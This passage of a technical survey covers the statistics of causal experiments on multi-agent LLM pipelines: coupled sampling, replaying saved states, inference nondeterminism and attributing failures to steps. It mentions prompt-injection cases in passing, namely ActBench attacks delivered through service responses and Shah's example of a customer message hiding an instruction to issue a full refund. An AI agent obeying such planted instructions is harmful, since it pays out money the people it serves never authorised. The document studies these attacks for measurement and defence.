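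The saving does not depend on whether Gumbel noise is the right model of what "would have" happened, because each arm still produces its outputs with the correct probabilities and the difference between the averages stays the same. But any quantity defined by comparing the members of a pair depends on whether they share draws. The patched pipeline pays where the unpatched one doesn't in 43% of pairs with independent draws and in 32% with shared draws. In Corvelo Benz and colleagues' experiments, a judge model compared answers from pairs of models. Llama 8B and a compressed version of it tied for first place by average win rate when the noise was independent, but the original alone ranked first when it was shared. A researcher should therefore define a patch's effect as a difference between averages, not as the share of pairs it changes, unless the way of pairing is part of the question.

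Coupling helps most with small effects. If all the pairs that differ do so in the same direction, an effect of size Δ has a per-pair variance of only Δ − Δ². Detecting the difference between 50% and 51% would then take about 780 pairs instead of 39,000 runs per arm. In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind and use it to train search agents. They rerun part of a task with one decision changed and the later noise unchanged. The estimated effect had the wrong sign for 6.9% of decisions, compared with 21.7% when the reruns were independent.

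### When coupling stops working

Most of this benefit disappears once the two texts diverge. Surio and colleagues calculate how soon that could happen. Suppose the patch moves at most a share ε of the probability from some tokens to others at each step. The chance that two coupled runs produce the same L tokens is then at least

[(1 − ε) / (1 + ε)]^L

For 200 tokens, this guarantees identical texts in 67% of pairs if ε is 0.001, but only 2% if ε is 0.01. The real figures may be higher because the formula describes the worst case.

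To keep the noise aligned when the texts differ in length, Surio and colleagues label each noise value by the agent's turn, the line within that turn and the position within that line. After an insertion, the noise lines up again at the start of the next line. With these labels, both payment agents can also start their replies with the same noise, even if the two triage reports have nothing in common. That alone would lower the variance in the refund example from 0.436 to 0.346.

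Poor coupling may fail to reduce the variance, but it does not bias the estimate. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, makes this point about economic simulations with several agents, where shared seeds help only if the outcomes are positively correlated. A negative correlation increases the variance, and *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) gives a counterexample to the claim that pairing always reduces it. In the refund pipeline, a sampler that reversed the order of the two messages after the patch would raise the variance to 0.59 if only the triage agent's draws were shared. A small pilot with shared draws shows whether the correlation is positive or negative. The researcher must then calculate the standard error from the differences within pairs, since the usual formula for two independent groups would ignore any reduction in variance from pairing.

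### Reweighting messages from the logs

If the logs already contain thousands of unpatched messages with their outcomes, a researcher may hope to estimate the patch's effect without running the receiver again. Importance weighting does this by giving each logged message the weight

w(m) = P(m | do(A = a′)) / P(m | do(A = a))

and averaging w · Y. Calculating the weight takes one pass of the patched sender over the saved text and one of the unpatched sender. In the refund example, an approval gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and a refusal 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The unpatched pipeline pays after an approval in 18% of runs and after a refusal in 8%, so the estimate for the patched pipeline is 3 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.58, which is correct.

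Unequal weights make the logs less informative. The effective share of the sample is about 1/E[w²], where E[w²] is the mean squared weight over logged messages. Here E[w²] is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 2, so 1,000 logged runs give about the same precision as 500 equally weighted runs.

A message's weight w is a product of one ratio per token, and the effective share shrinks exponentially with message length. Let D be the KL divergence of the patched sender's messages from the original ones, which is the average of log w over the patched sender's messages. The average of w² over the original messages equals the average of w over the patched ones, which is at least e^D because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The effective share is therefore at most e^−D.

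Suppose the patch causes a divergence of 0.05 nats per token, about the same as turning an even choice between two tokens into a 66:34 choice at every position. Over 200 tokens, D is 10, and the effective share is at most e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000. A million logged messages would then have an effective sample size of at most about 45.

In practice, nearly all the logged messages get weights close to zero, and the few messages with very large weights are usually missing from the sample. The estimate can therefore look stable and still be badly wrong. One warning sign is an average weight far from 1, because the true average is 1. Reweighting also can't account for messages missing from the logs because the original sender could never write them, for example when top-p sampling excluded one of their tokens.

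A researcher could weight messages by their verdict instead of their full text. The weights would again be 3 and 0.5, but this assumes that the patch affects payment only through the verdict and not, for example, by making the reports more confident. Estimating the verdict's probability under the patch also usually requires sampling messages from the patched triage agent, and giving those messages to the payment agent avoids the assumption. Li and colleagues also reran their agents from every step instead of estimating outcomes from logged decisions, though they acknowledge that this takes a lot of computation.

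### Runs of one request belong together

A claim about refund requests in general needs many requests, and repeated runs of the same request cannot substitute for them. Suppose the patch's effect varies across requests with a standard deviation of 0.25, and a single pair of runs has a variance of 0.436. The standard error of the average effect is then:

| Requests | Pairs of runs per request | Standard error |
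|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 0.049 |
| 30 | 500 | 0.046 |
| 60 | 25 | 0.037 |

Running the same requests ten times as often hardly improves the estimate, while spreading the original number of runs over twice as many requests improves it a lot. The simplest correct analysis calculates one average effect per request and takes the standard error across requests. If several requests come from the same customer or paraphrase one another, the researcher also has to group them, which statisticians call clustering. On a reading test in which many questions shared each passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large with clustering as without it.

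Repeating runs on the same questions helps most when the variation comes mainly from randomness in the answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that this randomness usually mattered more than the choice of questions. In one comparison of two training runs that started from the same model, the standard error from the questions was about a sixth of that from the answers, so averaging repeated answers made much smaller differences detectable. But if a new question requires no more resources than a repeated run, adding one is at least as useful because it reduces both sources of error. Wang also notes that variation between questions is irrelevant if a researcher wants to know only about those particular questions.

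To study how Qwen3-8B screens job applicants, Macar and colleagues sampled 500 reasoning traces for each combination of résumé and name, and resampled only once from each sentence instead of 100 times. Because one rollout reveals very little about a sentence's effect, they grouped sentences with similar meanings and averaged the change in the interview rate over each group. These averages could show, for example, that calling a candidate overqualified usually discourages an interview, but not whether it did so in a particular trace.

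### Testing many components

If a researcher patches each of a model's 144 attention heads and none has an effect, about seven will still pass a test at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.58 standard errors. Detecting a payment rate of 60% against 50% then takes about 960 runs per arm for each head, instead of 385.

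Screening all the heads with a few runs each and then retesting the most promising ones usually takes less compute. The second test needs fresh requests and fresh runs, because the heads that score best in the screening do so partly by chance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, saw an estimate shrink on retesting while measuring how fine-tuning on harmful medical advice changed a model's behavior. In a preliminary run covering seven types of behavior, the rate of acceptable answers about self-interest fell by about 18 points. On newly written questions, it fell by 12 points.

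### When a model judges the outcome

A payment is easy to record, but deciding whether a reply is evasive or harmful often requires a judge, usually another language model. Suppose the judge recognizes 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. An effect of 0.32 then appears as (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.32 = 0.256. If the researcher knows both error rates from a sample labeled by hand, dividing by 0.8 recovers the true effect. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such error rates into the estimate.

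This correction fails if the patch changes the judge's error rates. Suppose half the replies are harmful in both arms, but the patched replies sound more alarming, so the judge wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones instead of 10%. The patch then appears to raise the rate of harm by 5 points. More runs would make this false result look more certain.

Studies disagree about how much judges matter, mainly because they measure different things. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) attributed 43.8% of the variance in a safety benchmark's average score to the choice of judge and another 16.7% to judges disagreeing about particular items. In the paper's safety and political examples, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributed more than 94% of the variance on a conversation benchmark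 to differences in judges' overall strictness. But Kaplan found that the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise.

Messing and *CyclicJudge* studied a model's absolute score, which a strict judge lowers. Kaplan studied the difference between two versions of a model, where a judge's strictness mostly cancels out. Kaplan also had the judge score the same replies twice, which measures how inconsistent it is but not whether it favors one version. The effect of a patch is also a difference, so one consistent judge may be enough for precision. It is still useful to check for bias by rescoring some replies with a judge from another model family, with each reply's arm hidden from both judges.

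### Showing that an effect is negligible

A study with 20 runs per arm will often show no significant effect even if the patch changes the payment rate by 30 percentage points. To claim that an effect is negligible, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher chooses in advance a margin within which an effect would be too small to matter. If the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside that margin, the researcher can rule out an effect beyond it in either direction at the usual 5% level.

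When the true effect is zero and payment rates are near 50%, an equivalence test with a margin of 5 percentage points needs about 1,700 runs per arm for an 80% chance of passing. Coupled sampling can reduce this to about 140 pairs if only 4% of pairs end differently, half of them in each direction. The average effect cannot be larger than the share of pairs that differ, so if the two runs end the same way in each of 60 pairs, the effect is below 5 points in either direction with 95% confidence.

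Before trusting such a result, the researcher should check that the procedure finds no effect where none exists. Kaplan sampled the answers of 40 model versions twice and compared each version with itself. On questions about self-interest, the 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. Kaplan also found that an unmodified model could vary by up to about 3 points between servers, so the patched and unpatched runs should share a server where possible.

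An equivalence result applies only to the conditions of the test. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was 75% harmful and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, their rates of acceptable answers about self-interest differed by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to +1.4. The whole interval is within a margin of 5 points. With reasoning switched off, the same two models differed by 30 points. Similarly, a patch to the triage agent could have no measurable effect on a payment agent that reasons about each request but a large effect on one that acts immediately.

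## Can a run be restored to the point just before a message?

To compare the effects of two messages, a researcher has to start the payment agent and its ledger from the same state each time. Suppose the agent reads "refund allowed" and pays the refund. The researcher then changes the message to "refund not allowed" and runs the agent again without resetting the ledger. The agent refuses to pay, but it would have refused after any message because the ledger already shows the refund as paid. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the new message prevented the payment.

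### What a researcher has to restore

Pakhomov and Nijkamp separate the history that an agent sees from the state of the system around it. For the payment agent, a researcher would have to restore both:

- the whole prompt, with its instructions, tool descriptions and earlier turns
- files, databases and any tool that remembers earlier calls, such as the ledger
- the random streams that determine the model's tokens and, in a simulation, which tool calls fail
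- open processes, such as a database connection.

The attention cache is an exception. The model has to recompute it from the edited prompt, because a saved cache would still contain the original message.

A researcher can restore a run by loading a saved snapshot of the system or by repeating the recorded actions from the beginning. Either method can fail without an error message. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps, the program kept using the databases it held in memory. When they cleared the memory before copying, all 25 restored copies across five tasks matched. They also describe an experiment by Min and colleagues, who repeated recorded actions to return to 590 points in AppWorld runs. Min and colleagues checked that both arms of the experiment used the same list of actions, but not that they reached the same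 state. The same actions can lead to different states if a tool sometimes fails.

A run cannot be restored to the point before a real payment or an email to a customer. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) therefore uses simulated tools and leaves real side effects out of scope.

### Why the same prompt gives different text at temperature zero

A model may write a different message even when its prompt is restored perfectly. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

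*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traced varying outputs mainly to the way servers batch requests. A server processes several users' requests together, in a batch, and the small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control. The paper also showed that the main cause is not the unpredictable order in which the parallel parts of a graphics processor finish, which is a common explanation. Repeating a matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times gave exactly the same numbers.

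The company's researchers gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 runs. After that, 992 runs gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty first ran each text alone twice and got identical results, so they could attribute later differences to batching. In batches of 32, a small Qwen model's preferred token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, always where the top two logits had been less than 0.05 apart. The effect also depended on text length. In one test, batches of 8 or 16 changed the gap between the top two logits at more than half the steps for 384-token texts, but batching never changed it for 512-token texts. Someone who tested only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that the model was repeatable.

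Rare changes add up over a long answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,319 grade-school math problems at three levels of server load. The load alone changed the text on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 484 for Llama-3.1-70B, but it changed the final answer on only 33 and 16, respectively.

### What it costs to remove this variation

Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add a request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. A test on a smaller model took 42 seconds with them instead of 26.

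Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% after building such kernels into SGLang, a widely used program for running models. It also introduced a per-request seed that makes the sampling noise repeatable above temperature zero.

This kind of deterministic mode slows down everyone who shares the server. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 11 requests at once on SGLang. When one request required repeatable output, the speed of the whole batch fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates tokens with the ordinary kernels, then rechecks those of the request that needs repeatable output in fixed-size groups and regenerates everything after a mismatch. With this method, the speed was 911 tokens per second.

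By November 2026, the slowdown had shrunk much further. Xin and colleagues kept most of the speed of ordinary kernels by fixing the few settings that would otherwise change with the batch. Each output token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as usual, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times in the built-in deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another program for running models. They also found that a seeded request's output in SGLang changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p sampling.

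The feature is becoming common but is not finished. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists it as still in beta, although the developers have tested it on dozens of models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a company's own batch-invariant kernels, which lose little speed. Outputs from *Detent* match only within one set-up, so a researcher who changes the number of processors between the two arms may still see differences.

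For small experiments, it is simpler to run one request at a time, or to always use batches of the same shape, as *BlockLock* (2026) does. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no changed tokens when they used 32-bit numbers, which take roughly twice the memory and computation.

None of this helps with a model that a company runs on its own servers. OpenAI tells developers to expect mostly identical outputs if the seed, the settings and an identifier for the server configuration match, but Microsoft warns that the responses can still vary. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested thousands of responses from OpenAI's models with fixed seeds and found occasional differences, concentrated at a few token positions. Some models don't let users set the temperature to zero. Claude 5 Sonnet, for example, ignores temperature and top-p settings, according to OpenRouter's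 *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a hosted model identical prompts with identical seeds at temperature 1, and none of four repeated calls gave the same response. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls did. Four calls is a very small sample, and the hosted service may have discarded the seed without reporting it.

### Exact replay and equal distributions

A restored run can match the original in two ways. In exact replay, it uses the same random draws and produces the same tokens and tool results. In distributional replay, it uses new draws, but each possible continuation is as likely as it was from the original state.

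Distributional replay is enough to estimate average effects, such as how much more often the payment agent pays after "refund allowed". Each run can make new random draws, as long as both arms start from a correctly restored state. A hosted model works if its behavior doesn't drift between the arms. Exact replay would only reduce the number of runs needed, by allowing coupled sampling.

To make a claim about Tuesday's run in particular, the researcher needs to be able to replay it exactly. If the unedited run gives a different result when repeated, a change that follows an edit may have nothing to do with the edit. Even exact replay doesn't establish what the triage agent would have written under a patch, because that also depends on the noise model the researcher assumes.

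The two kinds of replay need different tests. Suppose a researcher restores the refund pipeline perfectly to the point before the triage report and runs it again with new draws. The payment rate is 0.26, so the new run ends the same way as the original with probability 0.26² + 0.74², or about 0.62. A mismatch in 38% of cases would therefore not indicate a faulty restoration. The researcher has to test distributional replay by comparing rates over many runs with an equivalence test.

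### Snapshots that matched each other but not the live run

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (November 2026) showed how a snapshot can be restored incorrectly and still pass a natural test, which is to restore it several times and check that the copies agree.

The researchers used AgentCE-Bench, a simulated environment in which an agent fills in missing entries by calling tools. They compared the copies by calculating a hash of each one, a short code that changes if any of the saved data changes. With random tool failures switched off, all 144 main checks passed, as did checks on 17 states that a model had produced. The hashes also caught all 45 single changes the researchers made deliberately, but they can't detect differences in anything the snapshot leaves out.

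They then made tool calls fail at random, at a rate of 5% or 20%, and took snapshots of 24 states, a third or two-thirds of the way through various tasks. A fixed program that knew the correct actions continued from each state and retried any call that failed. The researchers compared its continuation with the live run, which had simply carried on:

| How they reached the state | Differed from the live run (5% failures) | Differed from the live run (20% failures) |
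|---|---|---|
| New run from the start, same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Recorded actions repeated, same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Snapshot restored, same seed | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Snapshot restored with the position of the random stream | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

For each state, they also restored five copies with the same seed. The copies had identical hashes and agreed with one another in all 24 states at both failure rates, including the states where all five differed from the live run.

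A seed sets the start of a sequence of random numbers. By the time of the snapshot, the live run had used part of that sequence, but each restored copy started it again, so all five copies got the same wrong numbers. The shared seed brought them hardly any closer to the live run than unrelated random numbers would have, with which about 11 and 20 of the 24 states would have differed. Saving the position in the sequence and restoring it removed every difference.

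This was a failure of exact replay. The restored copies drew tool failures at the correct rate, so an average over many different seeds could still have been right. An average over 100 copies with the same seed would not be, because all 100 would have the same draws. When the researchers used one seed for all the tasks, the 24 live runs produced only four distinct continuations.

This experiment used no language model, so it doesn't show whether a model would behave differently after a shifted sequence of tool failures. The program retried until it succeeded, so the final grades never changed, and comparing them alone would not have revealed the shift. Restoring the random stream was enough for this program, but another agent might depend on something else that the snapshot leaves out.

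Pakhomov and Nijkamp disclose that they saw both versions before choosing the one with a separate seed for each state as their main result. The choice doesn't favor their conclusion, because when all tasks shared one seed, the restored copies differed from the live run in 18 of 24 and 24 of 24 states.

### A certificate for restored runs

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who blames an agent's failure on its history to test the claim by running the agent again. The researcher would freeze the run partway through, change only the history the agent sees, and let it continue. The change could swap in filler of equal length, correct an earlier error, insert a new one, or attribute the same words to a different speaker.

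ActBench, a collection of attacks on agents, illustrates the problem with logs. The malicious text arrived in a response from an online service in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but 84.6% of the labeled tasks delivered it that way to begin with. After adjustment for the type of attack and behavior, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the logs couldn't show whether service responses were more or less dangerous than local files.

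Their proposed standard also requires a replay certificate, which measures how closely restored runs match a reference run when nobody has edited the history. For a claim about one run, the certificate would report how often restored runs match the reference exactly under shared random draws. For a claim about averages, it would show that a named outcome, such as the payment rate, stays within a margin fixed in advance. Researchers would also have to show that their test can detect a faulty restoration, and measure agreement on the model service they actually used.

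None of the earlier experiments that Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined reported such a certificate. Shah comes closest, with a tool that reports how often replayed actions match the recorded ones, but Shah's paper gives no figure. The standard is also untested, because Pakhomov and Nijkamp have designed a full experiment but not run it.

A researcher can restore one state, copy it and give each copy a different message. Any mistake in the restoration is the same in both copies, so the difference between their results is a valid effect of the message, even without the live run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp accept this, but it is the effect in the restored state, which may differ from the effect in the live run. Suppose the customer's record carried a fraud warning on Tuesday that the snapshot omits. In the restored state, "refund allowed" raises the payment rate from 0.1 to 0.9. On Tuesday, the payment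 agent might have refused after either message.

To learn how the payment agent responds to messages in general, it is therefore enough to compare two runs from the same restored state, provided that state is realistic. To explain Tuesday's refusal, the researcher also has to show that the restored state matches Tuesday's. In both cases, the control has to be a restored run with the original message. If the edited run were compared with the original live run instead, the difference would include any mistake in the restoration.

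### Edited histories in an unedited world

Even after a perfect restoration, editing the message can create an impossible situation. Suppose the triage agent marks the customer's record as verified when, and only when, it approves a refund. If the researcher restores the state after an approval and changes the message to "refund not allowed", the record is still marked as verified. The payment agent then faces a combination that the pipeline never produces, even though the triage agent could have written the edited message.

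With the payment rates from the earlier example of a marked record, the results would be:

| Message | Record | Payment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refund allowed | Marked | 1.0 |
| Refund not allowed | Marked (impossible in this pipeline) | 0.5 |
| Refund not allowed | Unmarked | 0.1 |

Swapping only the message while holding the record fixed lowers the payment rate by 0.5, which is a controlled direct effect. If the triage agent had refused the refund, it would also have left the record unmarked, and the rate would have been lower by 0.9. The 0.5 may not be a good measure of the effect of the words alone, because the payment agent may be reacting to the contradiction between the message and the record.

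The same thing happens when a researcher corrects an error in a coding agent's transcript but leaves the faulty code in the repository. The agent then reads that it fixed a function and finds the function still broken. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, the inherited files did far more damage than the inherited conversation, so a test that repaired only the conversation could miss most of the harm.

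To measure the total effect, the researcher can restore the run to a point before the triage agent acted and rerun the agent from there until it refuses, so that the message and the record come from the same decision. If that point is no longer available, the researcher would have to edit both together, which requires finding everything else that the approval changed.

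## Which message or step caused the final outcome?

Many pipelines have several text boundaries. Suppose a lookup agent retrieves an order, the triage agent writes its report, the payment agent decides, and a fourth agent writes to the customer. The pipeline then pays a refund it should have denied. To find which step to fix, a developer can read the transcript and judge, or restore the run to just before each step, rerun it several times, and count how often the outcome changes.

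### Reading the transcript

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, the standard test of the first approach, in which a language model reads the transcript of a failed run and names the step that caused the failure. The test consists of failed multi-agent runs in which people marked the decisive error, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In 2025, the best methods found the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the right step in only 14.2%.

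Scores have since risen. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a model draw a graph of how the steps depend on one another and then hypothetically correct some of them. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on the activations of a model that reads the transcript. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply prompts five recent commercial models.

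| Method | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, five commercial models | 42.9–52.4% | 25.0–39.3% |
| DCFA, average over six models | 44.8% | 20.7% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |

The rows come from different selections of runs, so small differences between them mean little. The highest score on long runs, 39.3%, is 11 of 28, with a 95% interval from 24% to 58%.

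Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 Who&When cases and found the marked step doubtful in 14. GPT-5's answer matched the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the doubtful ones. The agents had often tried several plans, each with its own mistake. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also criticizes benchmarks that accept only one answer.

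*Who&When Pro* avoids doubtful labels by creating the errors. It replays a successful run exactly up to some step, injects an error there and lets the run continue to failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known faulty step. On 1,251 of the text runs, Jin and colleagues found that prompted models scored between 21% and 64%, while ReCast scored 91.4% after training on other runs from the same benchmark.

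A model can score high on this benchmark without tracing causes. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that scores each step using only that step's text. It found 95% to 100% of the injected errors in the two agent systems that record reasoning. In one of them, a text-game agent, the recorded reasoning stopped at the injected error in 310 of 311 runs. Models fine-tuned on these runs scored at least 99.7%, while GPT-4.1 scored 58.8%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the fine-tuned models lost 31 to 99 percentage points, and models without this training lost at most 9. ReCast also learned from the benchmark's labels, so part of its 91.4% may come from similar cues.

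### Re-running from each step

Causal Agent Replay, the replay tool by Shah, tests steps by changing them and continuing the run. It records the state from which the agent acts at each step, the action, the tool's result and a final outcome scored from 0 to 1. It offers five interventions:

| Intervention | What changes at step k | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | Only the random draw | The triage agent writes its report again |
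| Set the action | The agent's output | The report becomes "refund not allowed" |
| Set the observation | The tool's result | The database returns a different delivery date |
| Edit the context | The history that the agent reads | An instruction hidden in the customer's message disappears |
| Change the policy | The model, from step k onward | Another model writes the report and everything after it |

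Shah bases attribution on resampling. The tool keeps every step before k as it was, has the same model redraw step k from the same state, and lets the run continue. It repeats this many times. Since the observed run ended badly, the effect of step k is

effect(k) = 1 − P(bad outcome | steps before k kept, step k and all later steps redrawn)

The unpatched refund pipeline pays in 26% of all runs and in 90% of runs with an approval. This example assumes that the lookup always returns the same order. In the observed run, the triage agent approved the refund and the payment agent paid it.

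| First step redrawn | Rate of wrongful payment | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Triage report | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Payment decision | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Confirmation | 1.00 | 0 |

The lookup appears to matter as much as the triage report, although it returned the same result every time. Redrawing an early step also redraws every later one, so the effect attributed to the lookup comes from the new triage report.

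Shah chooses the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Shah calls this the point of commitment, the last point at which redrawing a step might have saved the run. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. Redrawing the tool call changes nothing because the call only carries out the decision, so the rule correctly selects the decision.

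### When the latest step is the wrong one

The rule is less reliable if later steps have some randomness of their own. In the refund pipeline, the payment decision has a small effect of 0.10, so the answer depends on the number of reruns. With an ordinary percentile bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed outcomes, the interval excludes zero once at least four reruns end well. With 20 reruns per step, the rule selects the payment decision only 13% of the time and the triage report otherwise. With 100 reruns, it selects the payment decision 99% of the time, even though the triage report contributed more, so adding data makes the attribution worse.

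A judge's mistakes can make the rule select an even later message. If the judge wrongly passes 5% of bad outcomes, 100 reruns of the confirmation will produce at least four apparent rescues 74% of the time. The rule would then select the confirmation, which was written after the money had gone. Shah recommends scoring outcomes by fixed rules where possible.

The rule also tends to select safeguards. Suppose a final checker catches 40% of wrongful refunds but missed this one. Redrawing the checker's verdict would prevent the refund in 40% of runs, so the rule selects the checker even if the triage report caused the problem. Who&When's definition would select the triage report, because correcting it is the earliest sufficient repair. A developer might reasonably want to fix either, but neither definition can be used to test the other.

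Some runs fail even though no step made success impossible. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) examined 596 failed runs by customer-service agents in simulated airline and retail systems. They searched each run for the first database change that made the correct final state unreachable, and found one in only 66. In most of the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task could still be completed. Redrawing the decision to stop might save such a run, so the latest-step rule would tend to select that decision even if an earlier misunderstanding led to it.

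Their labels also show why agreement with a benchmark is weak evidence that a late step caused a failure. When no change to a step would have prevented the failure, they marked the point where the agent gave up. On those failures, always naming the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time, without reading the run. On failures where replay had confirmed a decisive step, that strategy did about as well as chance.

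### Comparing a message with its alternatives

Subtracting the next step's effect from each step's effect removes the contribution of later draws. In the refund example, this leaves 0.74 − 0.74 = 0 for the lookup, 0.74 − 0.10 = 0.64 for the triage report and 0.10 − 0 = 0.10 for the payment decision. These differences add up to the total of 0.74.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, estimate the same quantity with a method called C3, which they developed for training teams of agents. The credit for a message m, given everything written before it, is

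credit(m) = E[Y | history, m] − E[Y | history]

If Y is 1 when the pipeline pays, an approval by the triage agent gets 0.9 − 0.26 = 0.64, and a refusal gets 0.1 − 0.26 = −0.16. To estimate the credit, C3

1. restores the run to the point just before the message
2. samples several alternative messages from the same agent, with the same history
3. inserts each alternative and runs the later agents to the end several times
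4. subtracts the average outcome of the other alternatives from each alternative's average.

The alternatives are on-policy, and the later agents remain free to respond differently, since their response is part of the message's effect.

On a two-agent chain for math problems, C3 ranked alternative messages by running four continuations from each. Its rankings correlated at 0.69 with a separate reference that used 16 continuations, while two such references correlated at 0.73 with each other. A critic, a model trained to predict outcomes from the same runs, reached only 0.29, so predicting a message's value was a poor substitute for running continuations from it.

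Given the sampled alternatives, the variance of each credit estimate from later randomness is

σ² · n² / (B · (n − 1))

where n is the number of alternatives, B the total number of continuations at that point and σ² the variance of the outcome after a given message. In the refund example, σ² is 0.09, so four alternatives with four continuations each give a standard deviation of 0.17. The formula has no term for the number of agents, but a longer chain has more messages to test. Ten messages at this precision require 160 continuations. In six workflows with two to ten messages, the observed variance was 0.90 to 1.07 times the predicted one.

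These estimates are unbiased only if the restored state is complete, or if the rerun redraws whatever is missing with the correct probabilities.

Chen and colleagues show that comparing each report with no report would shift the credit of every alternative at that point by the same amount. The possible reports would keep their ranking, but the amounts of credit would no longer be comparable between agents.

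Another way to avoid redrawing later steps is to keep them as they were. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaces one of an assistant's turns in a conversation but replays the user's later messages exactly, so the result excludes any effect that works by changing what the user says next. In the refund pipeline, keeping the payment decision fixed would reduce the triage report's measured effect on payment to zero.

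### When failure needs two bad messages

Suppose a fraud checker also reports to the payment agent, which pays only if the triage agent approves the refund and the fraud checker raises no concern. When a request should be refused, the triage agent and the fraud checker each err with probability 0.3, independently, and in the observed run both erred.

| Messages kept from the observed run | Rate of wrongful payment |
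|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
| Triage report only | 0.30 |
| Fraud report only | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

The two messages together raised the rate by 0.91. Testing them one at a time gives a different total:

- If the other bad message stays in place, redrawing either one lowers the rate from 1.00 to 0.30. Each gets 0.70, for a total of 1.40.
- If the other message is redrawn too, keeping either bad message raises the rate from 0.09 to 0.30. Each gets 0.21, for a total of 0.42.

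The problem gets worse as mistakes become rarer. If each agent is wrong only 1% of the time, the first test gives each message a responsibility score of 0.99, for a total of nearly 2. The second test gives each message about 0.01, as if neither mattered.

C3's credits do add up to 0.91, but the split depends on which agent writes first. If the triage agent does, its bad report raises the rate from 0.09 to 0.30 and is credited with 0.21. The fraud report then raises the rate from 0.30 to 1.00 and is credited with 0.70. Reversing the order would swap these credits, although the agents play the same role.

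The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, removes this dependence by averaging over all orders. Let v(S) be the rate of bad outcomes when the steps in set S keep their observed values and the other steps are redrawn. The share of step i is

φ(i) = average over all orders of [v(steps before i, plus i) − v(steps before i)]

Here both messages get (0.21 + 0.70)/2 = 0.455. The shares always add up to the difference between keeping every step and keeping none.

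With ten steps, there are 1,024 possible sets, so Shah's tool samples random orders and pairs each with its reverse. It also reruns a set each time the set comes up, because reusing an earlier result would make the confidence intervals too narrow. Sampling 100 orders with 20 runs per set would take about 20,000 runs.

Shah tested the method on a small synthetic system with these probabilities and a third step that had no effect. The estimated shares were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. Their sum was 0.909, close to the exact value of 0.91. In another three-step system, where only the middle step mattered, the latest-step rule correctly identified that step.

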